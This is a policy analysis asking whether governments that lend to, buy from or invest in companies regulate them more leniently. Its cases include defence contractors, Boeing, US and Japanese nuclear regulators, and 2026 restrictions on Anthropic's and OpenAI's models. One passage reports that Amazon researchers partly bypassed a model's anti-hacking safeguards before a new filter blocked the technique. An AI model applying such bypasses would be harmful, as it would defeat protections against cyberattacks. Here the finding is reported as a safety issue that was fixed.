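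### Barring a supplier from public contracts

A government can punish a supplier by no longer buying from it. In the United States, a federal agency can suspend a company from new contracts while it investigates wrongdoing, usually for up to a year, or debar it, usually for up to three. Either step normally applies across the federal government. The company can generally finish its existing contracts, and an agency can make an exception for a compelling reason. The stated purpose is to protect the government, so a company that dismisses those responsible and improves its controls can argue that it is safe to deal with again.

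The official who decides whether to suspend or debar a contractor often works for the agency that needs its product. *Drawing Bead on Contractor Misconduct*, by the watchdog group POGO, says the government has long been reluctant to take either step against large contractors. Only about 7% of the more than 2,100 resolved cases in POGO's database were criminal prosecutions.

The Defense Department's own figures show that from 2013 to 2017 it signed more than 15 million contracts, worth over $334 billion, with companies that had been in trouble over fraud (Aftergood 2019, *Defense Contracting Fraud*). That is slightly more than the roughly $320 billion that GAO says the department committed to contracts in 2017 alone. But the figures are weaker evidence of leniency than they may seem, because a large company with thousands of contracts is almost bound to have faced some case. The total also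 includes companies that had only settled a case or been indicted, and it appears to count all of a company's contracts, however small the fraud.

Large companies may also escape debarment for a legitimate reason. A manufacturer with 100,000 employees can dismiss a manager who faked an invoice, but a small firm cannot easily remove an owner who did the same. A fair test would compare large and small suppliers that had committed similar offences and reformed to a similar extent.

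*Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) compares federal agencies' purchases from companies before and after whistleblowers accused them of defrauding the government. The agencies didn't reduce the total value of their contracts with the accused companies, but they replaced about 14% of their cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones, mostly for services. Cost-plus contracts reimburse a supplier's costs and add a fee, so a supplier can inflate its costs. The agencies were therefore protecting themselves while they kept buying. An accusation may be false, so continuing to buy is not always leniency.

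Regulators seem less reluctant to punish government suppliers when they aren't the buyers themselves. CAP Action, a left-leaning advocacy group, cites a Senate investigation which found that 58 of the 200 largest workplace-safety penalties and back-pay awards between 2007 and 2012 were against government contractors. The group presents this as proof that the government rewards lawbreakers, but it also shows that the Labor Department was willing to punish companies that other departments relied on. Some of those departments may not have known about the violations, since GAO found that defence officials may lack ready information on suppliers' safety records.

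### Boeing and the importance of a second supplier

The US government has barred Boeing, one of the largest American defence suppliers, from contracts in some cases and let it off in others. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing rocket units because employees had obtained thousands of pages of documents from a competitor, Lockheed Martin. It also transferred about $1 billion of launches to Lockheed. The suspension lasted 20 months, so even a very large supplier can't count on avoiding punishment.

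The Air Force could be strict with Boeing because Lockheed also had a rocket. In 2006 the two companies merged their launch businesses, with the government's approval. For several years after that, the Air Force had almost no other way to launch its heaviest satellites, so suspending the merged business would have left satellites on the ground.

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Justice Department charged the company with deceiving the federal aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software. A conviction could have led to Boeing being barred from government contracts, although the Defense Department could have made exceptions. In March 2025, while the criminal case was still open, the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter jet. Two months later, prosecutors agreed to drop the case in return for payments and safety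 improvements, and a judge dismissed it in November.

The government's reliance on Boeing may have influenced prosecutors, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it. Prosecutors offered Boeing a settlement in 2021 and a plea deal in 2024, which a judge rejected. Both offers show that they had already wanted to avoid a trial long before the fighter contract.

The aviation regulator doesn't buy Boeing's planes and was harsher. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing many billions of dollars, and limited production of the plane after a panel blew off one in January 2024. But it grounded the plane only after China and the European Union had. Its long practice of letting Boeing employees do much of the safety certification is a more likely reason for the delay than any military contract.

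### When the state has promised to buy

An offtake commitment can make a government depend on a company even more than an ordinary contract does. Debarment works mainly by threatening to withhold future business, but a government that has promised to buy a data centre's computing time for ten years has already committed that business. It may have to keep paying a lab that it would otherwise have refused to hire again. Cancelling the contract could also bankrupt the project, because its lenders relied on the promised payments.

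The government would lose the service as well as the money, and the size of that loss depends on how quickly it could find a replacement. Suppose a tax agency uses a lab's model to process returns, and losing it would cause $20 million of disruption a week. The disruption would cost $80 million if another lab could take over in four weeks, but $1 billion if the agency had built its systems around the model and needed 50 weeks to rebuild them. In the earlier example, a halt cost society $2 billion and the possible harm was $200 billion. A regulator that added the disruption to the cost of that halt would raise its threshold from 1% to 1.04% in the four-week case and to 1.5% in the 50-week case.

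The government can choose how much to depend on a single lab. Committing to buy computing time makes it less dependent than committing to buy one lab's model, because the chips can usually run other models. If a regulator halted one lab's model, officials could run a competitor's in the same data centre, provided the contract allowed it and the halted lab didn't operate the site.

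## What does the history of nuclear power loans show?

Federal loans to nuclear plants seem to have made the US government reluctant to stop lending, but there is no direct evidence that they made its safety regulator more lenient. The clearest American case of lax nuclear regulation resulted from an agency's mission to promote reactors, when the government had few loans to protect. In Japan, a new regulator barred the state's own power company from running its most valuable plant for more than two and a half years. The US government's current position is less tested, because it promotes reactors, lends to their builders and may share in the profits of the company that designs them.

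### The agency that promoted and licensed reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for making nuclear weapons, encouraging companies to build reactors, and protecting the public from those reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within a single agency. The AEC's successor published their history, which makes it more credible.

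In January 1956, a group of utilities applied to the AEC to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that can make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was the first application under a programme that offered companies free research in government laboratories, help with their own research costs and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

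In June, while the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. He was trying to show an impatient committee that the industry was making progress. The commissioners approved a "conditional" permit on 2 August, by three to one. One of the majority, Harold Vance, admitted that they wouldn't ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might "delay a very important program". The AEC refused to give its advisers' report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to Congress only in confidence.

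The decision was less reckless than it may sound, because the AEC's own staff thought that tests the company had promised would answer the advisers' questions, and the company would need a second licence before it could run the reactor. Refusing would have lost the AEC a showcase for its programme but little money, since its help to the project was mostly a subsidy that nobody had to repay.

The government took on a much larger financial risk in 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, so the government promised to cover up to another $500 million. Walker and Wellock find that the AEC kept giving priority to the industry's growth after the act passed. If money had been the AEC's main concern, the act should have made it stricter, because an accident could now cost the government a lot, while refusing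 a permit would still cost it very little.

The act did improve oversight in another way. Senator Clinton Anderson attached amendments that required the AEC to publish its advisers' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked the amendments but accepted them because it badly wanted the insurance.

The AEC was still putting promotion first in 1970 and 1971, when experiments in Idaho suggested that reactors' emergency cooling systems might not work. In a small model, about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result didn't show that real systems would fail. But the AEC withheld the result even from its congressional oversight committee. The news would have come at a bad time, because the AEC was asking President Nixon to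 support a new breeder reactor. It had already taken money from safety research on existing reactors to pay for breeder development.

The AEC also spent much less on regulating reactors than on developing them. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), regulation got $9 million of the $239 million the AEC spent on the two activities in 1969, or 3.8%. By 1974 regulation's share had risen to 14%, but the committee still called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished".

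After the Detroit dispute, Congress had considered separating the AEC's promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, but congressional staff advised against it because a purely regulatory agency might struggle to recruit experts. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted the split, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over safety. The Senate committee wanted to end the conflict between promotion and regulation, and to bring the government's scattered energy research together during an energy crisis. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that the NRC opened in January 1975 and that the AEC's promotional work passed to an agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. So when the government began guaranteeing loans for reactors three decades later, the lender and the regulator were separate agencies.

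### Lending to Vogtle

Congress created the loan guarantees in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, when no American company had started building a new reactor for decades. The first nuclear project to win one added two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors to the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners were Southern Company's Georgia Power and several non-profit and municipal utilities.

| Date | Event | Federal loans closed so far |
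| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2010 | Energy Department offers $8.3 billion, with conditions | None |
| February 2012 | NRC licenses the two reactors | None |
| February 2014 | Georgia Power and Oglethorpe Power get their loans | $6.5 billion |
| June 2015 | A group of Georgia cities gets its loans | $8.3 billion |
| March 2017 | Westinghouse files for bankruptcy | $8.3 billion |
| March 2019 | Energy Department lends a further $3.7 billion | $12 billion |
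| July 2023 and April 2024 | The reactors enter service | $12 billion |

Although officials called the support a guarantee, the money came from the Federal Financing Bank, an arm of the Treasury. The government was therefore both lending the money and guaranteeing its repayment.

President Obama announced the first offer himself, but it was conditional on the NRC's decisions. The Department of Energy's *Obama Administration Announces Loan Guarantees to Construct New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010) lists, among the offer's conditions, an NRC finding that the reactor design met NRC requirements. Southern accepted the offer in June 2010, but final approval still depended on a licence, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2010), a group that campaigns against wasteful spending. If the NRC had refused the licence, the government would have lost no money on the loans.

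The president would have been embarrassed, though, and his administration was clearly keen on the deal. *Vogtle 3 and 4 Conditional Loan Guarantees* (Koplow and Chang, 2013) reviews hundreds of documents that an environmental group obtained by suing the Energy Department. In one email, staff were told to "move our first nuclear power deal forward". The energy secretary, Steven Chu, discussed loan terms with the heads of at least two of the borrowers, and the White House was in contact with companies involved in the project.

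Some of the terms were generous. The department estimated that the borrowers should pay between $195 million and $370 million to cover the risk of default, or 2.3% to 4.4% of the maximum loans. The average for the office's other completed guarantees was 12.5%. Georgia Power would repay almost none of the principal until the loan's final years, and the White House budget office said it didn't want to see that arrangement again. After negotiations, the department seems to have cut an annual fee from $300,000 to $200,000 per borrower.

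Koplow and Chang report no pressure on the NRC, and they had no obvious reason to leave it out if they had seen it, since two environmental groups supported their review. But this is only weak evidence that there was none. They were looking for risks to taxpayers, and their documents came from the lender's files and mostly dated from before the NRC's vote. Officials had also blacked out much of the text.

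### Did the promised loans influence the licence?

The NRC voted four to one to license the Vogtle reactors in February 2012, 11 months after an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactor cores to melt at Fukushima in Japan. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, who voted against, agreed that the reactors met the pre-Fukushima rules but wanted the licence to require the owners to make all the safety changes prompted by the disaster before starting the reactors.

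Jaczko feared that the owners could otherwise avoid some of the changes. Under the NRC's "backfit" rule, the owner of a licensed plant can often avoid a new requirement if its cost outweighs its benefit, unless the NRC considers it essential. He also pointed out that owners of existing plants had taken decades to fix known fire protection problems. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC had put general safety conditions into new licences and worked out the details later.

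The NRC's staff replied that they didn't yet know enough to write such a condition, and that including one might suggest they doubted the reactors' safety. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki, speaking for the majority, said there was "no amnesia" about Fukushima, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project*.

Neither argument concerned the loans, and Jaczko's 13-page dissent doesn't mention them. That omission doesn't prove much, because a dissenter is unlikely to accuse colleagues of protecting a loan in a formal opinion. The make-up of the majority is somewhat better evidence that the loans didn't influence the vote, since two of its four members were Republicans, who had little political reason to protect a Democratic president's showcase project.

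The NRC acted on some of Jaczko's concerns within weeks. In March 2012 it ordered plants to protect emergency equipment better and to install better gauges in the pools that hold used fuel. Both orders covered the newly licensed Vogtle reactors, according to the NRC. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues first lessons-learned orders* explains that the NRC also exempted these orders from the usual backfit test, so the owners could not avoid them by arguing that they cost too much.

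Jaczko's broader worry was reasonable. In January 2019 the NRC voted three to two to drop a proposed requirement for plants to prepare for newly calculated flood and earthquake risks. But that decision applied to the whole industry, and most American reactors had no federal loan.

The V.C. Summer project in South Carolina planned two reactors of the same design as Vogtle's, and the NRC licensed them on 30 March 2012, also by four votes to one with Jaczko dissenting (Scheele, 2012, *NRC approves two new reactors in South Carolina*). Summer's private owner had been a finalist for a federal guarantee, but the government never gave it one. If the Vogtle guarantee had swayed the commissioners, at least one of them might have voted differently on Summer.

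Summer's licence included some of the new post-Fukushima requirements, while the Vogtle reactors received them by separate order. *Chairman Jaczko's Comments on SECY-12-0069* (Jaczko, 2012) attributes the difference to "unfortunate timing", because the NRC approved the requirements after it had voted on Vogtle and before it voted on Summer. Jaczko had opposed both licences, so he had no reason to make excuses for any favouritism by the majority.

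The NRC's conduct during construction is a better test of whether a government protects money it has already lent than the licence vote, which came two years before the first loan closed. In 2021, when the government had committed $12 billion, NRC inspectors found that builders had put safety-related cables too close together at one of the Vogtle reactors. The NRC issued two formal findings and stepped up its inspections. This shows that it kept enforcing its rules, but it also let the owners load fuel in 2022, so the case doesn't show that it would have been willing to stop the project altogether.

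### Why Vogtle continued when Summer stopped

Westinghouse's bankruptcy in March 2017 left both projects unfinished and far over budget. Summer's owners abandoned the project that July, after spending about $9 billion. South Carolina owned 45% of it through a public utility, Santee Cooper, whose board voted to suspend construction before the private owner abandoned the project. A government-owned company can therefore stop a failing project, although customers still had to pay much of the cost.

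Vogtle's owners continued construction. In September 2017, six months after the bankruptcy, the Energy Department offered them up to $3.7 billion more, which increased the federal commitment by 44%. The loans closed in 2019. The two reactors opened about seven years late, at a total cost of more than $30 billion, roughly twice the original estimate.

The first loans may have helped keep the project alive. According to Koplow and Chang, the 2010 terms gave Georgia Power and Oglethorpe Power only five years to repay, instead of about 30, if they cancelled the reactors. By cancelling, the companies would have lost a very cheap loan as well as two half-built reactors. And if the project had failed, the Energy Department would have had to explain its support.

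However, Vogtle had other advantages besides the federal loans. Georgia's utility regulator let the owners keep charging customers for construction. Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, paid them about $3.7 billion to settle its obligations, while Summer's owners were due only about $2.2 billion. It is therefore uncertain whether Vogtle would have stopped without the federal loans.

At Vogtle, the pressure to keep lending may have reduced the need for leniency on safety. A government that can lend more to cover a delay has less reason to want its regulator to back down, as with the halted lab in the earlier example. The extra lending puts more risk on taxpayers without making people who live near the plant less safe.

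The Vogtle owners also had other ways to repay. Georgia Power as a company owed the money whether or not the reactors worked, and payments from its captive customers protected the Treasury from a loss. Most AI labs have no such customers, so a lender to a lab would have more reason to worry about a halt than the Energy Department had at Vogtle.

### How a Japanese regulator stopped the state's own company

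Japan is a much harder test, because its government badly needed one nuclear plant to reopen. The Fukushima disaster left the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), with compensation and clean-up bills it could not pay. In July 2012 a state-backed fund put ¥1 trillion into the company and received just over half of the voting rights. The fund also advances money for compensation, which TEPCO and other power companies repay over many years.

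Japan's government planned to recover about ¥4 trillion of decontamination costs by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit. Since the shares had cost ¥1 trillion, they would need to be worth about ¥5 trillion. TEPCO's best hope of earning more was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world, whose seven reactors had all been idle since 2012. TEPCO has estimated that running one of them would improve its finances by around ¥100 billion a year.

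Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) nevertheless kept the plant shut. In September 2020 a TEPCO employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room. Inspectors then found that equipment for detecting intruders had been broken at several places, without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 the NRA banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented it from running the reactors.

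The NRA kept the ban in place despite pressure from the top of the government. In August 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida named the plant's two newest reactors among those he wanted to restart from the following summer. But in May 2023 the NRA decided that TEPCO had still not met 4 of the 27 points it was checking, and extended the ban. It did not lift the ban until December 2023.

If one reactor would otherwise have run for those 32 months, the ban cost TEPCO roughly:

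¥100 billion × 32 ÷ 12 = ¥267 billion

The ban probably cost the government much less than it first appears, because the reactor might not have run anyway. TEPCO discovered in early 2021 that it hadn't finished some of the safety work, and the governor of Niigata, the prefecture where the plant stands, had not agreed to a restart. Even after the NRA lifted its ban, TEPCO needed almost two more years to win his approval. Still, Kishida's plan shows that ministers wanted the ban lifted.

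Before the Fukushima disaster, TEPCO was a private company, and its safety regulator was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO had led to the disaster. Regulators were lenient when TEPCO was private and became stricter once the state owned most of it. The regulator's legal position seems to have mattered more than the state's investment.

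Three reactor meltdowns also gave the NRA public support that most regulators never have and that an AI regulator set up before any disaster would lack. TEPCO's offence was also unusually clear. Somebody had entered the control room with another person's card, so the NRA didn't have to decide whether a reactor had a 1% or 3% chance of an accident. Under the decision rule, a financial stake should matter most in borderline cases, so the ban is weaker evidence about how the NRA would handle an uncertain risk.

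The Japanese government's stake in TEPCO may even have made some officials more cautious. Another serious accident would probably have made the shares worthless and ended support for nuclear power across Japan, so a few more months of delay might have seemed reasonable.

The plant's supporters had failed to hurry the regulator, and they still had to persuade local politicians. In October 2025 TEPCO offered ¥100 billion to support the region around the plant. Niigata's governor agreed to a restart in November, and the prefectural assembly backed him in December. TEPCO started one of the plant's two newest reactors on 21 January 2026, shut it down the next day because of a control-rod alarm, and started it again in February. The other stayed shut because TEPCO had missed an October 2025 deadline to build a backup control facility for use after a terrorist attack.

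### The US government as Westinghouse's partner

In October 2025 the US government agreed with Westinghouse and its owners, the Canadian companies Brookfield and Cameco, on a plan to build at least $80 billion of Westinghouse reactors in the United States. The government agreed to arrange financing and to help the projects get permits and approvals. In return, it could receive 20% of any cash that Westinghouse pays its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. It becomes entitled to this share only once it has made final commitments to build the $80 billion of reactors.

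The government may also be able to make Westinghouse sell shares to the public by January 2029, if the company is worth at least $30 billion. The profit share would then become a right to shares worth 20% of the company's value above $17.5 billion. If the company were worth $40 billion, the government's right would be worth:

($40 billion − $17.5 billion) × 0.20 = $4.5 billion

If the NRC then found a fault in the AP1000 and Westinghouse's value fell by a quarter, to $30 billion, the government's right would be worth $2.5 billion, a fall of 44%. But if the company's value fell below $17.5 billion, the government would have nothing more to lose. It therefore has some of the same incentive to take risks as shareholders in a heavily indebted company.

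The Energy Department followed this in June 2026 with conditional loans of $17.5 billion to help pay for ten AP1000 reactors. (The sum happens to match the threshold in the profit-sharing deal.) *Trump admin to roll out $17.5B to help deploy large-scale nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) describes the loans as the lending office's most aggressive effort yet to back nuclear power, and links them to electricity demand from data centres. The money would pay for parts that take a long time to make. Up to five loans would each cover two reactors, which Westinghouse would own jointly with a power company.

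The borrowers would have more of their own money at risk than some of the borrowers at Vogtle did. According to the Department of Energy (2026), Westinghouse and its partner must each commit $500 million to a project before it can draw on the loan. With an average loan of $3.5 billion, their $1 billion would be about 22% of the total from both sources. At Vogtle, Oglethorpe Power and the Georgia cities' utility planned to borrow their entire share of the cost.

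However, the timing may be worse for safety than it was with Vogtle. The announcement of the Vogtle offer listed the NRC's approval as a condition, while the 2026 announcement mentions only "technical, legal, environmental, and financial conditions", which may well include a licence. If the department pays for reactor parts before the NRC has licensed a site, and the NRC then refuses, the government could be left with a loan secured on parts that the project can't use. Another AP1000 project could probably use them if the problem were the site, but a problem with the design would affect all ten reactors.

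The Summer project may also be revived. Santee Cooper has chosen Brookfield to try to finish the two abandoned reactors, so the federal government could end up with a financial interest in a project it declined to support the first time.

### A regulator under new orders

President Trump began to reshape the NRC before the government acquired any interest in Westinghouse. In May 2025 he signed an executive order requiring the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and reconsider its limits on radiation exposure. The same day, he set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without publicly giving a reason.

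The order also required the NRC to cut the staff and duties of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. In 1956, the AEC had kept the committee's warning about the Detroit reactor from Michigan's governor. The president could not abolish the committee by order because Anderson's amendments had written it into law in 1957.

The order came five months before the Westinghouse agreement and 13 months before the reactor loans, so neither can have caused it. The administration wanted more reactors, which probably explains all three. Pressure on the NRC is also much older than these loans. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the agency. In one episode, which became known as the NRC's "near-death experience," Congress threatened deep budget cuts in the 1990s, when the government was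 not lending to new reactors.

The NRC is still separate from the Energy Department, but the changes since 2025 have removed some of the protection that this separation gave it at the time of the Vogtle vote. The president has promised to help Westinghouse with approvals, his government could profit from the company's success, and he has shown he is willing to dismiss a commissioner. A commissioner who thinks a reactor needs another year of tests now has more reason to worry about the consequences of saying so than Jaczko had in 2012.

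The NRC has become faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, months ahead of schedule. The government is paying up to half of the project's cost, but the speed of a review is weak evidence of its quality. Reviewers might have skipped difficult questions, or they might have had more staff and fewer pointless forms.

No public evidence so far connects a lower safety standard at any American reactor to the government's loans or to its possible share of Westinghouse's profits. These interests have had little opportunity to affect safety standards, because the 2026 loans were conditional when the department announced them and the NRC approved the AP1000 design long ago. A fault in the reactors now running at Vogtle that also affected the ten new ones would be a better test, because the NRC would have to decide whether to demand an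 expensive change to a design that the government had promised to build, had lent money for and hoped to profit from.

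## Is there evidence of this effect in AI policy so far?

There is no good evidence so far that a government has gone easier on an AI lab to protect its own money. In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. It was gentler with OpenAI, which has more financial ties to the state, but the two companies had also behaved differently. France, whose public investment bank owned shares in Mistral, fought EU rules that would have covered the company, but Italy took the same position without a comparable lab to protect.

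### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence would come from two labs with a similar safety problem, only one of which owed the government money or had it as a shareholder. If the regulator halted only the other lab's model, and neither the risk nor the labs' conduct explained the difference, the financial stake would be a likely cause. It would also be evidence if a regulator became more lenient with one lab, but not its rivals, soon after the government bought shares in it.

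Documents could settle the matter more directly, for example an email in which an official cites a possible loan loss as a reason not to act. Congress needed about three years and several subpoenas to get the documents on HSBC. The American decisions on AI models are only months old, so the lack of such an email is only weak evidence against the effect.

Forbearance is hard to detect without a public rule, and the United States has none for new models. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for them in early August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden technology adviser, called the approval system "opaque, almost vibes-based". If officials let a risky model through because of a government loan to its developer, nobody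 outside government could compare the model's test results with the standard it should have met.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending their own systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

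On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The department lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

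While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had made such a request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and launched the model on 26 June. Only around 20 partners got access, and the government had to approve each customer, which were stricter limits than OpenAI had expected (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

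| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government action | Order, three days after release | Request, before release |
| Immediate effect | Offline for everyone | About 20 approved partners |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |
| Link to the Ohio project | None known | In talks to lease the campus |
| Talks about federal shares | None, according to Reuters | 5% under discussion |

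The Anthropic case is weak evidence about financial conflicts of interest, because the government had almost no money at risk. It does show that officials can act within days against a product already on sale when the government has little at stake financially.

The OpenAI case is slightly more informative. On 10 June, The News International's *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was in talks to lease the planned campus on federal land, and that the campus could cost at least $500 billion to build. The government still restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later. But a 13-day delay was unlikely to stop OpenAI from signing a 20-year lease, so officials didn't have to choose between safety and the project. OpenAI signed the lease in August.

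### Why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request

The difference in treatment is consistent with the government protecting a company it hoped to own part of, but it could also reflect how the two companies responded to government requests. *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (RedState, 2026), relaying an Axios report, cites an administration official who said that the government had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined. OpenAI agreed when asked and described its limits as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), though it had just seen Anthropic face export controls after reportedly refusing.

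Anthropic was also already on bad terms with the administration. Since February the Defense Department had been trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over its contract for classified systems. OpenAI signed a similar contract the day after that dispute came to a head. A government might well treat a company it was fighting in court more harshly than one it was working with, even if it had no financial stake in either.

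Anthropic also complained that the government had singled it out. The company reported that every model it tested could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. If the tests are right, the government treated the same capability differently in two companies' products. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

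Financial ties are still a poor explanation. The government also left Anthropic's older models on sale, although several of them passed the same test, as did Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. So it singled out Anthropic's newest models, rather than companies without public backing. A plausible safety reason is that Fable shares an underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Someone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would gain much more than someone who did the same to GPT-5.5. Amazon's researchers hadn't fully bypassed them, but officials may have feared that the next attempt would succeed.

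### One department with many jobs

The Commerce Department combines lending, investment and regulation more than any other part of the US government. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter that imposed the export controls, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

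Commerce also promotes the industry. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI in 2025, Lutnick said the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (U.S. Department of Commerce announcement). The department runs a programme to increase exports of American AI, and it holds the government's CHIPS Act stake in Intel. It announced the Ohio project jointly with the Energy Department (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*). Lutnick also chairs the committee that recommends how to invest Japan's $550 billion.

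Lutnick could therefore recommend Japanese money for a power plant that depends on OpenAI, oversee the testing of OpenAI's models and restrict their release. Sam Altman also reportedly talked to him, President Trump and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about giving the government shares in OpenAI (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company*). Lutnick is close to being a single minister in charge of both the money and the regulator, but there is no public sign that he has held back from restricting a model to protect an investment.

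Other officials limited Bessent's control. The request to OpenAI came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, neither of which makes loans. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a growing clash between the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and Bessent, whom Amazon had contacted about Fable. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

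Axios reports that Bessent raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, which doesn't fit the picture of a finance ministry that opposes safety measures to protect its investments. A treasury has far more to lose from an attack on the banks than from a two-week delay to a model, so its financial interests can make it stricter when the danger is to the financial system. It might be less strict if the likely victims were hospital patients and it had guaranteed $20 billion of the lab's debt.

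The legal basis for the June order also left Lutnick a lot of discretion. Export controls normally cover goods or information that leave the country, but American models stay on American servers when foreign customers use them. According to Reddie, the department seems to have treated access by a foreigner as an export even if the person was in the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether the rules allow this, since under the department's own past guidance, potential access to controlled information isn't enough to count as an export.

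When Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June, he reserved the right to change its scope later and the list of approved users "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). A minister with such wide discretion could favour a company in which the government has invested without having to explain why. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies go to court, though it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

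CAISI is in a weak position to resist pressure from above. In April the department removed the centre's new leader, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and the centre still had no permanent head in August. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote in a letter that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer (Khanna, 2026). That would be political interference rather than the protection of an investment, but a minister could use the same power to protect an investment.

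Officials' private interests are a separate problem. Public Citizen, a consumer group, lists potential conflicts of interest at the department, starting with Lutnick, a former chief executive of a financial firm. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asks why the department gave the United Arab Emirates licence-free access to sensitive technology after Emirati entities had reportedly put half a billion dollars into a Trump family cryptocurrency business. If the investment influenced that decision, it would be a case of personal enrichment with no gain to the state, and laws that limit government lending would not have prevented it.

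### Did OpenAI offer shares in return for lighter oversight?

The timing of OpenAI's offer looks suspicious. The *Financial Times* reported it on 2 July, while GPT-5.6 was still restricted, and the government approved the wide release six days later. According to the newspaper, as quoted by a German blog, *FT* (2026), the motive was to "clear political obstacles" by giving the administration a financial interest. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a "political move" to gain favour than a way to benefit the public. Zuckerman thinks the labs may also want insurance against their struggle to make a profit.

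Altman was talking to the same officials about the release and the 5% stake. He told CNBC that OpenAI had gone back and forth with Lutnick and Bessent before the release and had made "many changes", but didn't say what they were (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). In the same interview, he said the reports about the stake had contained "a lot of inaccuracies", without specifying which parts were wrong.

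However, Anthropic got its models back first, and Reuters reported that the company had not discussed giving the government a stake. So a lab didn't need to offer shares to win approval. Axios reports that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, so OpenAI likely couldn't have delivered the shares in time. The talks might still have earned it some goodwill, but that would be very hard to prove or disprove.

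OpenAI replies that a stake would give ordinary people a share of the gains from AI. The shares could, for example, go into investment accounts for American households. Altman had talked about a public wealth fund before the dispute over GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had also argued for giving citizens capital. In the week of the *Financial Times* report, Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

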